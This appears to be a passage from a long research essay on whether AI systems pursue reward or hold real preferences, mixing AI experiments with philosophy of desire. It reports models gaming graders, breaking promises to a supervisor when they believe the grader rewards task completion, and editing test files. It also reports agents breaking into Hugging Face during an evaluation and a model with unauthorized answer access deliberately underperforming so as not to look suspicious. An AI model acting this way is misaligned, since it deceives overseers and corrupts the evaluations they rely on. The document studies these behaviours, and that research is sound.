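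The researchers gave two copies of the same model extra training on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, because a model told in the prompt what the grader likes might not believe it or might suspect a test. In one set of documents, the grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code while users prefer single ones. The other set reverses this. The choice of quotation mark makes no difference to how a program runs. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the model has no example to copy.

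Let R be the proportion of programs in which the model mostly uses double quotation marks. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = R(grader likes double, users like single) − R(grader likes single, users like double)

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader's preference and negative if it follows the users'. The documents need to give the grader and the users opposing preferences. When earlier versions gave only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it, so the gap couldn't show whom they were trying to please.

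To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The results mostly matched the training, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The original model had already leaned that way.

They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run meant to improve the abilities of OpenAI's o3 model, which included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed comparatively little. The rise was clear in some sets of tasks and uncertain in others.

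Another test involved keeping a promise, which matters more than the use of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then turned out to need the tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set reversed the two. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

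| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing, its odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high at the early checkpoint and nearly 70 times as high at the late one. The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents, so the documents mainly changed how honest it was when it thought honesty would score well. A test on falsifying records gave a similar pattern.

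This is strong evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader. But it comes from one training run and fairly short tasks, and the checkpoints were not the model that the public used. Extra training on documents may also change more than the intended belief, though that would not easily explain why the effect grew between checkpoints.

It is less clear that the model wanted reward. It may have treated the grader as the authority on what counts as a good answer, as a student learns what an essay is from the person who marks it. The documents make this explanation less likely, because they state that the company's leadership wants the opposite. But the model never had the chance to take a reward without doing a task, and Turner's definition depends on that case.

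### Reward hacking and the desire for reward

Possible evidence of what trained systems pursue comes from reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend, for example by writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of calculating them. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

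Turner replies that "reward hacking" covers two things. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended solution to its task, such as copying the test answers. In reward optimization, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the program that calculates it. He thinks nearly all observed cases are specification gaming, which his 2022 essay did not address. He also cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. The model did so in far less than 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials.

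A model that copies in test answers may only have learned that copying works, which in Mallen's terms would be part of a kludge. But cheating can come with a more general tendency to suit the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks and that had learned to cheat by editing the test files. When choosing between two ways of writing a loop, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figure rose from 2 to 15. A narrow habit of editing test files would not explain why a model changes its coding style to suit the grader.

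A model's written reasoning can mention reward without showing that the model values it. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in about 30 per cent of the transcripts. Turner points out that a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" could be using "reward" loosely for doing well, repeating what it has read about AI systems, pursuing reward for some further purpose, or valuing it for its own sake. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a way of separating some of these cases. Users claim to be the model's graders, and a second model then reads the first model's reasoning and records separately whether it mentions the grader, gives the grader as a reason to comply, or suspects a test.

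A model can also reason about a grader without writing that reasoning down. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training. Even so, a model that thinks about its grader may still care about the task itself.

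Turner has said he would change his mind if a system chose reward over a completed task more than 70 per cent of the time in a wide range of situations, interfered with the reward signal itself, and had learned this from ordinary training. The experiments with o3 don't meet this standard, but they show that models can pursue what the grader rewards in a way that goes beyond finding unintended solutions. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022.

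Mallen suggests a test that comes close to Turner's standard. Developers would give a system real control over its own training in a sealed environment, truthfully tell it so, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A system that wants reward now should accept, even if the developers will replace it afterwards. An influence-seeker should refuse, because it would lose its place. Some existing behavior may already point in this direction. According to Højmark and colleagues, a version of Claude Mythos that had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers deliberately handed in a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It gave up some of its score to avoid being caught, which a system might do to protect its reward or something else.

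An honest offer reveals little about what a system pursues if the system doesn't treat it as real. When researchers told OpenAI's gpt-5.5 in a prompt that the grader and the user preferred different styles of code, it treated the contrast as a test and wrote in the user's style. Another model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Both acted as a model devoted to its users would, so their choices can't show whether either model was devoted to its users.

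## Do language models represent particular things as better or worse?

A single choice is weak evidence of what a language model prefers, because the model may be answering at random or responding to signs that it is being tested. Researchers can use thousands of choices to check whether it ranks things consistently, then look inside the network for whatever produces the ranking.

### From paired choices to a utility

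In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

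They then fitted a utility to every outcome using a Thurstonian model, which resembles the Bradley-Terry formula but uses the bell-shaped normal curve. It assumes that the utility of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Suppose keeping the heirloom vase has an average utility of 1 and receiving a kayak has 0. If both variances are 0.5, the model keeps the vase Φ(1) of the time, or about 84 per cent. If both variances are 2, it keeps the vase about 69 per cent of the time.

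Some set of numbers will fit any choices best, so the researchers tested whether the numbers predicted choices left out of the fit. The predictions were more accurate for larger models, whose choices were also more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in about a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles.

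Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, and their rankings carried over better to open-ended questions. For example, models were asked which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire. On questions of this kind, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The painting example is closer than the kayak example to the family's preference for its vase, because the museum has only one of each painting, whereas any kayak would do, as any sloop would do for Mary on one reading.

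The fitted numbers also imply trades that a model might never admit to. Mazeika and colleagues described outcomes with different quantities of the same good, such as lives saved in various countries, and fitted a curve to the utilities:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Researchers compared the curves and calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. When asked directly, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's. The calculated trade may reflect a real preference that direct questions fail to bring out, but it was inferred from many forced choices, and the model never chose that trade itself.

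### When the wording changes

GPT-4o consistently chose $10,000 over a car, and the car over $1,000. When the amount was $3,000, it answered "A" even after the researchers swapped the options. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model says "A" when it is indifferent. They found that counting such answers as an even split made the estimated utilities much better at predicting other choices.

Another possibility is that GPT-4o has no ranking between the car and the $3,000, as the family may have none between the vase and the grandfather's letters. Changing the amount slightly would help distinguish this from indifference. If the model kept answering "A" in both orders at $2,500 and at $3,500, it would be hard to call it exactly indifferent at every amount. The fitted utilities can't represent the lack of a ranking, because each is a single number.

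Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it stayed much the same in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and after long stretches of unrelated computer code. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) made deeper changes. They had open models play the dictator game, in which one player offers another a share of a pot of money and keeps the whole pot if the other refuses. A selfish player would offer nothing, but most of the models offered close to half, whatever the size of the pot.

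The offers depended heavily on how the prompt described the game. Mistral Small 3.2 recommended an offer of about 6 per cent when advising a player. It offered about 29 per cent when the prompt addressed it as the player, and about 51 per cent when the prompt described the game in the third person and then gave the model the player's role. The offers of two Llama 4 models fell to zero when Cook and colleagues rewrote the game as a currency trade, in which a discount for an institutional buyer replaced the other player's share.

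The currency result is weaker evidence against stable preferences than it seems. The two games have the same payoffs, but many people who would split a windfall with a stranger would not give a bank a discount. A preference for sharing with people would produce both choices. The rise in Mistral's offer from 29 to 51 per cent is much harder to explain this way, because Mistral was playing the same role in the same game.

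Cook and colleagues also found signs that the models were recalling what they had read. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 per cent by citing game theory and the offers that people commonly accept. In a less familiar job-search problem, nearly all the models sometimes accepted a permanent wage below their unemployment benefit, which no degree of impatience could justify. Cook and colleagues conclude that the models have structured preferences in simple games, but that these preferences are easy to shift and less consistent in complicated tasks.

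### A preference vector

Researchers can summarize a model's choices by fitting utilities to them, but the model itself may contain nothing like those utilities. Mazeika and colleagues could predict the utilities from the network's internal activity, and more accurately in larger models. However, that activity might only represent what the options are. If a model tends to choose mathematics, any activity that distinguishes mathematics from other options will predict its choices.

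Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, therefore looked for an evaluative representation, which encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context. An ice cream, in their example, may be represented as good or as cold, and only "good" is evaluative. They set three conditions for such a representation:

- It predicts what the model prefers across different tasks and contexts.
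- Its response to a task changes when the model's evaluation of that task changes.
- Altering it changes what the model chooses.

They gave two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, including real users' requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. The model chose one task of each pair to carry out, and the researchers fitted a utility to every task. They then showed the model one task at a time and recorded its activations, the numbers inside the network, at the marker that ends the user's message. A linear probe turns these numbers x into a predicted utility:

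μ̂ = w · x + b

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant b. Gilg and colleagues call the list of weights w the preference vector. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training, the correlations were still about 0.83 and 0.87. A probe on a text encoder, a separate network that represents what a text is about, did worse in both tests.

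The researchers added instructions such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" to change a model's evaluation without changing the task. The probe's scores for tasks about cheese moved with the model's choices, with a correlation of about 0.95. They also tried instructions that conflicted for a given task, such as loving cheese but finding mathematics tedious when the task was a mathematics problem about cheese. The correlation was then 0.88, although the instructions didn't specify which preference should count for more. In another test, they changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography from expressing dislike of an interest to expressing enthusiasm for it. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task matching that interest had the largest rise in score out of 50 tasks.

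A harder test used a persona, a character the model plays. By default it plays a helpful assistant, but a prompt can make it play someone cruel. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, and supplied a reply that carried out the request. The table gives the average score on Gemma for the harmful version minus the average for the harmless one.

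| | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The encoder processed the same conversations, including the description of the evil character, and its probe still scored the harmful versions lower, so a summary of the text was not enough to produce the reversal. The encoder is not a purely descriptive baseline, though, because the researchers trained its probe on the same utilities, and an instruction to lie did reverse its scores for true and false statements. In Qwen, the evil persona narrowed the gap between harmful and harmless requests but didn't reverse it.

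Finally, while Gemma was choosing between two tasks, they added the preference vector to the activations at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other. The chance that Gemma chose a task rose from about 1 per cent with the strongest push against it to about 99 per cent with the strongest push in its favour. A random vector of the same size had no effect. An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found a shift of only about 17 percentage points, on pairs where the model was already undecided. In the later study, they intervened earlier in the network, where the effect is strongest.

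The same method produced no comparable change in Qwen. Gemma therefore meets all three conditions, while for Qwen there is good evidence only of a state that predicts preferences and changes with them. Gilg and colleagues also found several directions in the network that track preferences, so they don't claim that the evaluative representation they found is the only one.

### A number with an object

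The preference vector assigns each task a single number, just as a reward function does. What differs is where the number is. Let ŵ be the preference vector scaled to a length of 1. We can split the activations at any point in the network into a part along ŵ and everything else:

x = x_rest + s ŵ

The probe's score depends only on s. A sonnet and an equation that Gemma likes equally have the same s and differ only in x_rest. Adding the preference vector raises s and leaves x_rest unchanged at that point. In the steering experiment, adding the vector to the activations for one task's words made Gemma choose that task, and Gemma then did it. So the network supplied the content of the task, and the scalar affected how the model treated it.

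The scalar in Gemma is attached to a representation of something, as a price tag is tied to a vase. The reward in an update rule is like a loose tag, whose number isn't the price of anything. If that is right, being a single number doesn't prevent a state from being part of a preference for a thing, as long as the rest of the system represents that thing.

Adding the vector might instead make a task more prominent to the network without making it seem better. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out every explanation based on prominence. But prominence alone would not explain why the scores of harmful and harmless tasks swapped when the cruel character was in place.

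The objects in this study are also tasks, not individual things. To test something closer to the family's preference, researchers could offer a model the tasks of packing "great-grandmother's vase" and packing "the replica of great-grandmother's vase". If the original still scored higher when the prompt called the replica more beautiful or more expensive, that would suggest that the model's valuation depends on which vase it is. The valuation would still rely on the descriptions being true.

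### Good, true and "yes"

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, suggest another reading of such scores. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They then found the direction along which its activations varied most across statements. This direction accounted for 26.3 per cent of the variation, and a statement's position along it had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's decision.

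The same direction appeared in other kinds of judgement. When the model classified words as positive or negative, positions along this direction correlated at 0.96 with positions along a direction derived from those words alone. For judgements of whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet, the corresponding correlation was 0.995. Lu and colleagues call the direction the Valence-Assent Axis because it seems to encode both what is good and what the model treats as true. Shifting the activations along it changed choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana". They found a similar axis in all eight models examined.

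Steering a model along the axis could also make it argue for something false. When steered to agree that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary, a model explained that i comes before h. This looks more like a tendency to say yes than like valuing anything. The preference vector may partly reflect the same tendency, since its scores also separated true statements from false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma.

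A system with a preference for a particular thing has to represent truth and goodness separately. After the cat has been in the hall, "the vase is broken" is true and bad, and a single position on one axis can't be both high because the sentence is true and low because the vase is lost. However, the axis accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, and Lu and colleagues think it is the most prominent part of a more complex structure, so other directions could distinguish truth from goodness. Testing both vectors on true bad news and false good news would help show which of the two they represent. The steering experiment on Gemma is already evidence against a simple "yes" signal, because the researchers pushed two tasks in opposite directions within one question.

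### The model or the character

If a sentence about cheese can change what Gemma values, it's unclear whether the preference is Gemma's. Gilg and colleagues tested whether the probe trained on the default assistant could also predict the choices of six other personas they gave Gemma, including a mathematician who dislikes open-ended work and a strategist who craves influence.

The evil persona is the most revealing case because its utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, so a probe that had learned only what the assistant likes should have failed to predict them. The probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with the evil persona's utilities, which is weak and accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation. In the earlier report, the correlation for a sadistic character of the same name was −0.16, so the result seems sensitive to the details of the method. The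 steering results are much stronger. Across the six personas, the same vector moved the chance of choosing a task from about 5 per cent to about 95 per cent on average.

This suggests that the characters partly share a scale but place different things high on it. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a further set of preferences common to all the characters, which one might expect if a single agent were playing them all. However, when they tested a version of Qwen that had learned a sadistic character through extra training rather than from a prompt, the assistant's probe was useless for predicting the sadist's preferences, and vice versa.

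On this evidence, the preferences belong to the character more than to the network. They can still be preferences for something, but they are less secure than a person's. An actor who plays a man bored by antiques stays just as fond of his own vase. Instructing Gemma to be bored by antiques would probably change its internal valuation as well as its performance, so a family couldn't count on its assistant to keep valuing the heirloom if somebody changed the prompt.

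### The world or the prompt

In Mazeika's study, a model's answer had no effect on whether it received a kayak or whether an asteroid struck. The model may therefore have been choosing the more suitable answer, with no preference about kayaks or asteroids. Gilg's models did get what they chose, because they went on to carry out the task, but the task was to write more text.

The preference vector might also measure only how well a task fits the persona prompt. Gilg and colleagues have good evidence against this. They made the evil persona choose the harmless task by pushing that task, even though the persona's prompt told it to enjoy cruelty. They also repeated the prediction test on eleven versions of a Llama model that had learned their characters through training and had no persona prompt. The probe from the original Llama predicted the preferences of all eleven versions better than the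 original Llama's own preferences did.

A preference about the world should also depend on what events are likely to lead to. Mazeika and colleagues found some sign of this in the larger models, which valued a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election at roughly the average of their values for the possible Democratic winners, weighted by each candidate's chances. Models also valued intermediate situations according to the outcomes they make likely, as someone might value hard work because it can bring a promotion. When the researchers reversed these connections, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the pattern largely disappeared.

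These results show that the utilities reflect a model of how the world works, but not that the preference is about the world, because a novelist also knows what would follow from what in a story. A more telling test would be to give a model control of a household robot and see whether it protects the vase when the cousin writes that all is well but the robot's sensors indicate otherwise.

### Reward or imitation

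A language model first learns to predict text written by people, and developers usually train it on rewards or human preferences afterwards. People often write about what they like and dread. A model could learn to represent things as good or bad from this text alone, because doing so would help it predict what a writer or character will say next.

In the earlier report on Gemma, a probe on the version that had only learned to predict text could predict the finished model's preferences, with a correlation of 0.63, but it carried over to new topics much less well than the probe on the finished model. The gap was largest on harmful requests, mathematics, code and other subjects that later training concentrates on. The early version may already represent what the character it is playing would value. Or it may represent only descriptions that correlate with being liked, much as an animal might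 register that a path leads to food without wanting the food, and later training may turn these descriptions into evaluations. Steering the early version could help distinguish these possibilities, since a description should affect choices less than an evaluation would.

Other evidence points to text as a major source. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models from different companies resembled one another, and suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. Lu and colleagues think their axis probably forms while a model learns to predict text, and that training on human feedback may refine it. But they studied only finished models and did not establish the axis's origin.

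Reward isn't necessary for changing such preferences, either. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly by having a language model vote on pairs of outcomes as people with various backgrounds. They then trained a small Llama model, without reward, to give each answer as often as the assembly had. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on new pairs rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. A model can therefore acquire a ranking of outcomes by copying the choices of others, and you couldn't tell from its fitted utilities alone whether it had learned the ranking this way or from reward.

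## Could learning from reward be what gives a system desires?

The small Llama model that copied a simulated citizens' assembly learned a ranking of outcomes without any reward. Training on reward could have produced the same ranking, and on an action-based theory of desire, it wouldn't matter how the model learned it. But Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and *In Praise of Desire* (2014), written with Nomy Arpaly, defend the theory that desires are states of the system that learns from reward. On that theory, how the model learned the ranking could matter a great deal.

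### Treating something as a reward

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. If desiring something were just being disposed to bring it about, he would want the radios to be on, but he doesn't seem to. Similarly, a robot that guards a vase by following a hand-written plan is disposed to keep the vase safe but doesn't seem to want it to be safe.

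Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, sets out Arpaly and Schroeder's alternative. On their view, to desire P for its own sake, or intrinsically, is to constitute P as a reward. By "reward" they mean whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. In their example, Juan, a beginning dancer, steps back in time with his partner, and she smiles. If Juan's brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, he wanted her to smile, probably because he wanted something the smile indicates, such as her approval.

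The brain's reward system estimates how much reward is about to arrive and registers how much does arrive. The learning signal δ is the difference:

δ = reward received − reward expected

If Juan expected 0.2 and the smile is worth 1, the signal is 0.8, and he becomes more likely to step that way again. The desire can't be the signal itself, because people keep their desires while asleep. Schroeder identifies a desire with a lasting organization of the system, under which a representation of the desired thing, if one occurs, will help to produce the signal. Pober compares this to a light bulb ready to come on at the flick of a switch.

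This is a claim about what desire is, not about what the word "desire" means. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, quotes Schroeder and Arpaly comparing desire to water, whose unfamiliar essence is H₂O. They start from what desires typically do, such as causing people to act, and look to neuroscience for what does this in the brain.

### Where the content comes from

Nothing in the number δ refers to a smile or a dancing partner. On Schroeder's theory, the content of a desire comes from the representation that feeds the signal:

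representation that the vase is whole → reward signal → learning

Any perception or thought can start this chain. Schroeder holds that people can desire exactly what they can perceive or believe to be so, because desires and beliefs draw on the same capacities to represent things. A woman who can think that her great-grandmother's vase is whole can therefore also want it to be whole. The signal may be the same number when she thinks of the vase and when she thinks of her daughter, but the desires differ because different representations produce the signal. The preference vector in Gemma similarly involved a scalar attached to a representation of a task, though nobody has shown that this scalar drives learning.

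The theory also distinguishes the object of a desire from the reward. False letters about his forest may produce a reward signal in the man who moved abroad, but only because they make him think the forest is standing. His desire is still for the forest, so no number of signals will satisfy it if the forest is gone.

Whether a desire can be for one particular thing depends on the representation that triggers the reward signal. Schroeder's examples include the desire that his father be happy, which concerns one man. But Pober describes the reward system as storing values for types of object. Arpaly and Schroeder also hold that when someone wants an object merely as an instance of a kind, that desire is secondary to an intrinsic desire for the kind. If the woman's signal depends on a representation of a blue vase of a certain shape, her intrinsic desire is for a vase like that, and a replica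 would satisfy it. If it depends on a representation of the vase that her great-grandmother owned, a replica would produce the signal only while she mistook it for the original.

### Wanting before having

Pober tests Arpaly and Schroeder's theory with two examples. Marge has never eaten frog legs and is disgusted by the thought of them, but she tries some out of politeness and loves them. Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it far too sweet. It seems obvious that Homer wanted the Milky Way and that Marge didn't want frog legs until she had tasted them. Yet Marge's reward system produced a positive signal and Homer's a negative one, so the theory seems to imply the reverse.

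They could reply that Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. On this view, Homer wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar would still provide it. Pober grants that this account of their desires is possible but doubts that it is right. He proposes instead that to desire P is for the reward system to *expect* P to be rewarding. This expectation is the low-level prediction that showed in Homer's watering mouth, not a belief.

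Pober's main argument concerns timing, and it draws on a 1992 experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues. Monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers after a light blinked. We can write the learning signal in a form that allows for predictions changing from moment to moment:

δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that arrives, and V is the reward that the monkey predicts from a given moment onwards. If the juice is worth 1, the signals in an idealized version of the experiment are:

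| | Early trials | Late trials |
|---|---|---|
| Light blinks | 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Juice arrives | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |

The monkeys' dopamine neurons, which Schroeder takes to carry the learning signal, shifted their response from the juice to the light in this way. A monkey has to press the lever before it gets the juice, so a response to receiving juice comes too late to make it press. Pober concludes that the momentary wanting that moves the monkey is predictive activity. A lasting desire for juice must then be the state that produces this activity, a readiness to respond to cues the monkey has learned to connect with juice.

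The content of a desire now depends on a connection as well as a representation. The monkey responds to the light, but it wants the juice. Likewise, a woman's reward system may respond when she sees the cabinet where her vase stands. As long as her brain connects the cabinet with the vase, this response belongs to a desire for the vase, not the cabinet.

Arpaly and Schroeder could answer that a desire can cause an action indirectly, since the monkey responds to the light only because juice was rewarding in the past. But then the state that directly moves the monkey is not a desire, which is an odd result for a theory that identifies desires by what causes action.

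They had considered a view like Pober's and rejected it, because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober replies that this difference, known as direction of fit, depends on how a system uses a state, not on the state's content. Someone can believe that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and also want it to be, and the content is the same in both cases. A state could therefore have the content of a prediction and still be a desire if the system uses it as one.

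This reply is only partly convincing, because the reward system also revises its predictions to match the world, as people ought to revise their beliefs. When the Milky Way disappoints Homer, the system lowers its prediction. Desires do change with experience, so Pober can say that this is how Homer stops wanting Milky Ways. But a person who wants peace doesn't normally want it less because war has broken out.

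The two theories also disagree about addiction, in which the reward system persistently predicts more reward from a drug than the drug delivers. If it predicts 3 units of reward and receives 1, Arpaly and Schroeder count only the 1 towards the addict's desire, while Pober counts all 3. Arpaly and Schroeder therefore blame the addict less for actions caused by the excess prediction.

### Is the reward system the right place to look?

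A review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Schroeder conflates two meanings of "reward". In ordinary language, a reward is something a person has earned or worked for, and it changes her later behavior because she consciously expects more of the same. In experimental psychology, a reward is whatever strengthens a tendency to behave a certain way, with or without her awareness. Schroeder argues that a theory of reinforcement learning reveals the nature of reward, and that a reward is something one desires, so the theory also reveals the nature of desire. The first premise uses the psychologist's sense of "reward" and the second uses the ordinary one. This is a good objection to that argument, but it doesn't affect the other argument for the theory, which relies on identifying what in the brain causes the things that desires cause.

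The review also describes a hungry child reaching for a roll. Schroeder holds that intrinsic desires are stable, and the wish for food comes and goes with appetite, so he has to say the child wants the roll only as a means of keeping blood sugar and similar quantities at their set levels. But the child surely wants to eat the roll for its own sake. The theory fits a lasting attachment to an heirloom better than it fits hunger, which is surprising because its evidence comes from animals working for food and drink.

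Haas offers a repair in her valuational theory, on which to desire P is to attribute either reward or expected value to P. Expected value is the total reward that P is likely to lead to. The attribution is subpersonal, meaning that a mechanism in the person makes it rather than the person herself. Drinking coffee may be rewarding, whereas grinding the beans has only expected value. Her theory therefore covers the desire to grind the beans, while the original theory covers only the desire for the coffee.

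Pober mentions a version of Quinn's man with the radios whose reward system produces the right signal whenever a radio comes on, although he still feels nothing and can give no reason for turning it on. If the original man didn't want the radios on, it is hard to see why adding a learning signal he doesn't feel would give him that desire. A defender can say that in real people the signal also directs attention and thought, so we have no clear idea what someone with the signal alone would be like. That may be true, but it suggests that these other effects are part of what gives people desires.

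Neuroscientists also disagree about what dopamine does. The review points out that dopamine cells respond to novelty and uncertainty as well as to reward, and that 14 per cent of those in the midbrain fire in response to unpleasant things such as pain, at least when the animal might be able to control them. Pober acknowledges that some researchers question whether the systems Schroeder identified compute reward. He therefore states his own theory in terms of what a reward system does and leaves open where in the brain it is.

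### What a rat knows about a pellet

In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment on whether rats know what they are working for. Rats earned one kind of food pellet by pressing a lever and received another kind for free. The researchers then paired one kind with an injection that made the rats ill, until the rats stopped eating that kind. When the rats could press the lever again, this time without getting any food, those that had stopped eating the earned pellets pressed less than those that had stopped eating the free ones.

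Psychologists call this method outcome devaluation. The illness had not followed lever-pressing, and the test delivered no pellets from which the rats could have learned that pressing now led to something nasty. So a rat that had stored only a number for pressing would have gone on as before. These rats must have stored which food the lever produced and combined this with how much they now liked it:

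value of pressing = Σ P(o | press) V(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. If a press produces a pellet half the time, and the value of the pellet drops from 1 to −1, the value of pressing drops from 0.5 to −0.5 without any new presses. Haas calls this kind of control goal-directed and associates it with model-based learning. Habits instead depend on values that the animal stored earlier, as in model-free learning. Adams found in 1982 that rats with much more training on the lever kept pressing even after he devalued the food.

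An early lever-press and a well-practised one can look the same but have different causes, and only the early one depends on a representation of what it will bring. In that representation, the number V(o) has an object, but the object is a kind of food, so one sugar pellet is as good as another. The rats want a pellet in the same sense that Mary wants a sloop when any sloop will do.

Bernard Balleine and Dickinson later found that rats that had become ill once after earning a food kept pressing for it until they tasted it again. Like Homer, these rats seem to have worked for something that would disappoint them. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory implies that they no longer wanted the food, since it would no longer have rewarded them. It seems more natural to say, with Pober, that they still wanted it because their reward systems hadn't yet changed the prediction.

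Other experiments test whether the learning signal is a single number. In 2017 Yuji Takahashi, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and colleagues reported that rats' dopamine neurons responded when chocolate milk unexpectedly replaced vanilla milk, or the other way round. The rats liked both flavours equally and got the same amount, so a signal for the difference between received and expected value should have been 0. The response could still have been a single number that measured surprise and was the same for either flavour. But in 2019 Thomas Stalnaker and colleagues showed that the pattern of firing across a small group of these neurons carried information about which flavour had arrived.

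These results make it doubtful that the learning signal in animals is purely scalar, but they don't refute the reward theories, which require only that a representation of P feed a learning signal. An animal that has to learn which reward a lever brings could benefit from a signal that distinguishes chocolate from vanilla. If a household robot receives a 1 for guarding the right vase, the 1 doesn't identify the vase, so the robot has to get that information from elsewhere.

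### Whose reward is it?

Pober defines the reward system by its inputs and outputs, which allows for artificial ones. But animals and trained machines differ in where their rewards come from. Nature doesn't assign a reward to eating an apple, so, as Haas explains, the animal must itself attach reward to what it tastes and feels, whereas engineers design a machine's reward. In the household robot's training, the camera program gives a reward of 1 for a whole vase. The robot's own network may also represent the vase, but the camera program doesn't use that representation to calculate the reward.

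Schroeder's theory therefore doesn't settle what, if anything, the robot wants. If the camera program counts as part of the robot, the robot wants whatever the program represents, which may be only a certain kind of image. If the program doesn't count, the robot has learned from rewards without constituting anything as a reward. A better candidate would be a robot that computed rewards from its own model of the house, as Hibbard proposed, and kept learning from them.

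Pober's theory requires a real connection in the system between a representation of a cue and a representation of the thing desired. Many artificial agents learn to predict reward, but that alone does not meet this requirement. The critic in CoinRun, for example, predicted the most reward just before the wall, but its predictions hardly depended on the coin. It therefore gave no sign of the connection that Pober's theory would need to treat the wall as a cue for the coin and conclude that the agent wanted the coin all along.

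### Doing one thing for the sake of another

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin asks what makes a trained system an agent. He compares AlexNet, a network that learned to sort images into 1,000 categories, with a network that learned to play Atari games from the score. Both learned to select outputs in response to inputs. But AlexNet's answer to one image had no effect on which image came next, and it was given the right answer for every image during training. The game-player's moves changed what it saw next, and it had to learn that a move that earns nothing now can lead to points later.

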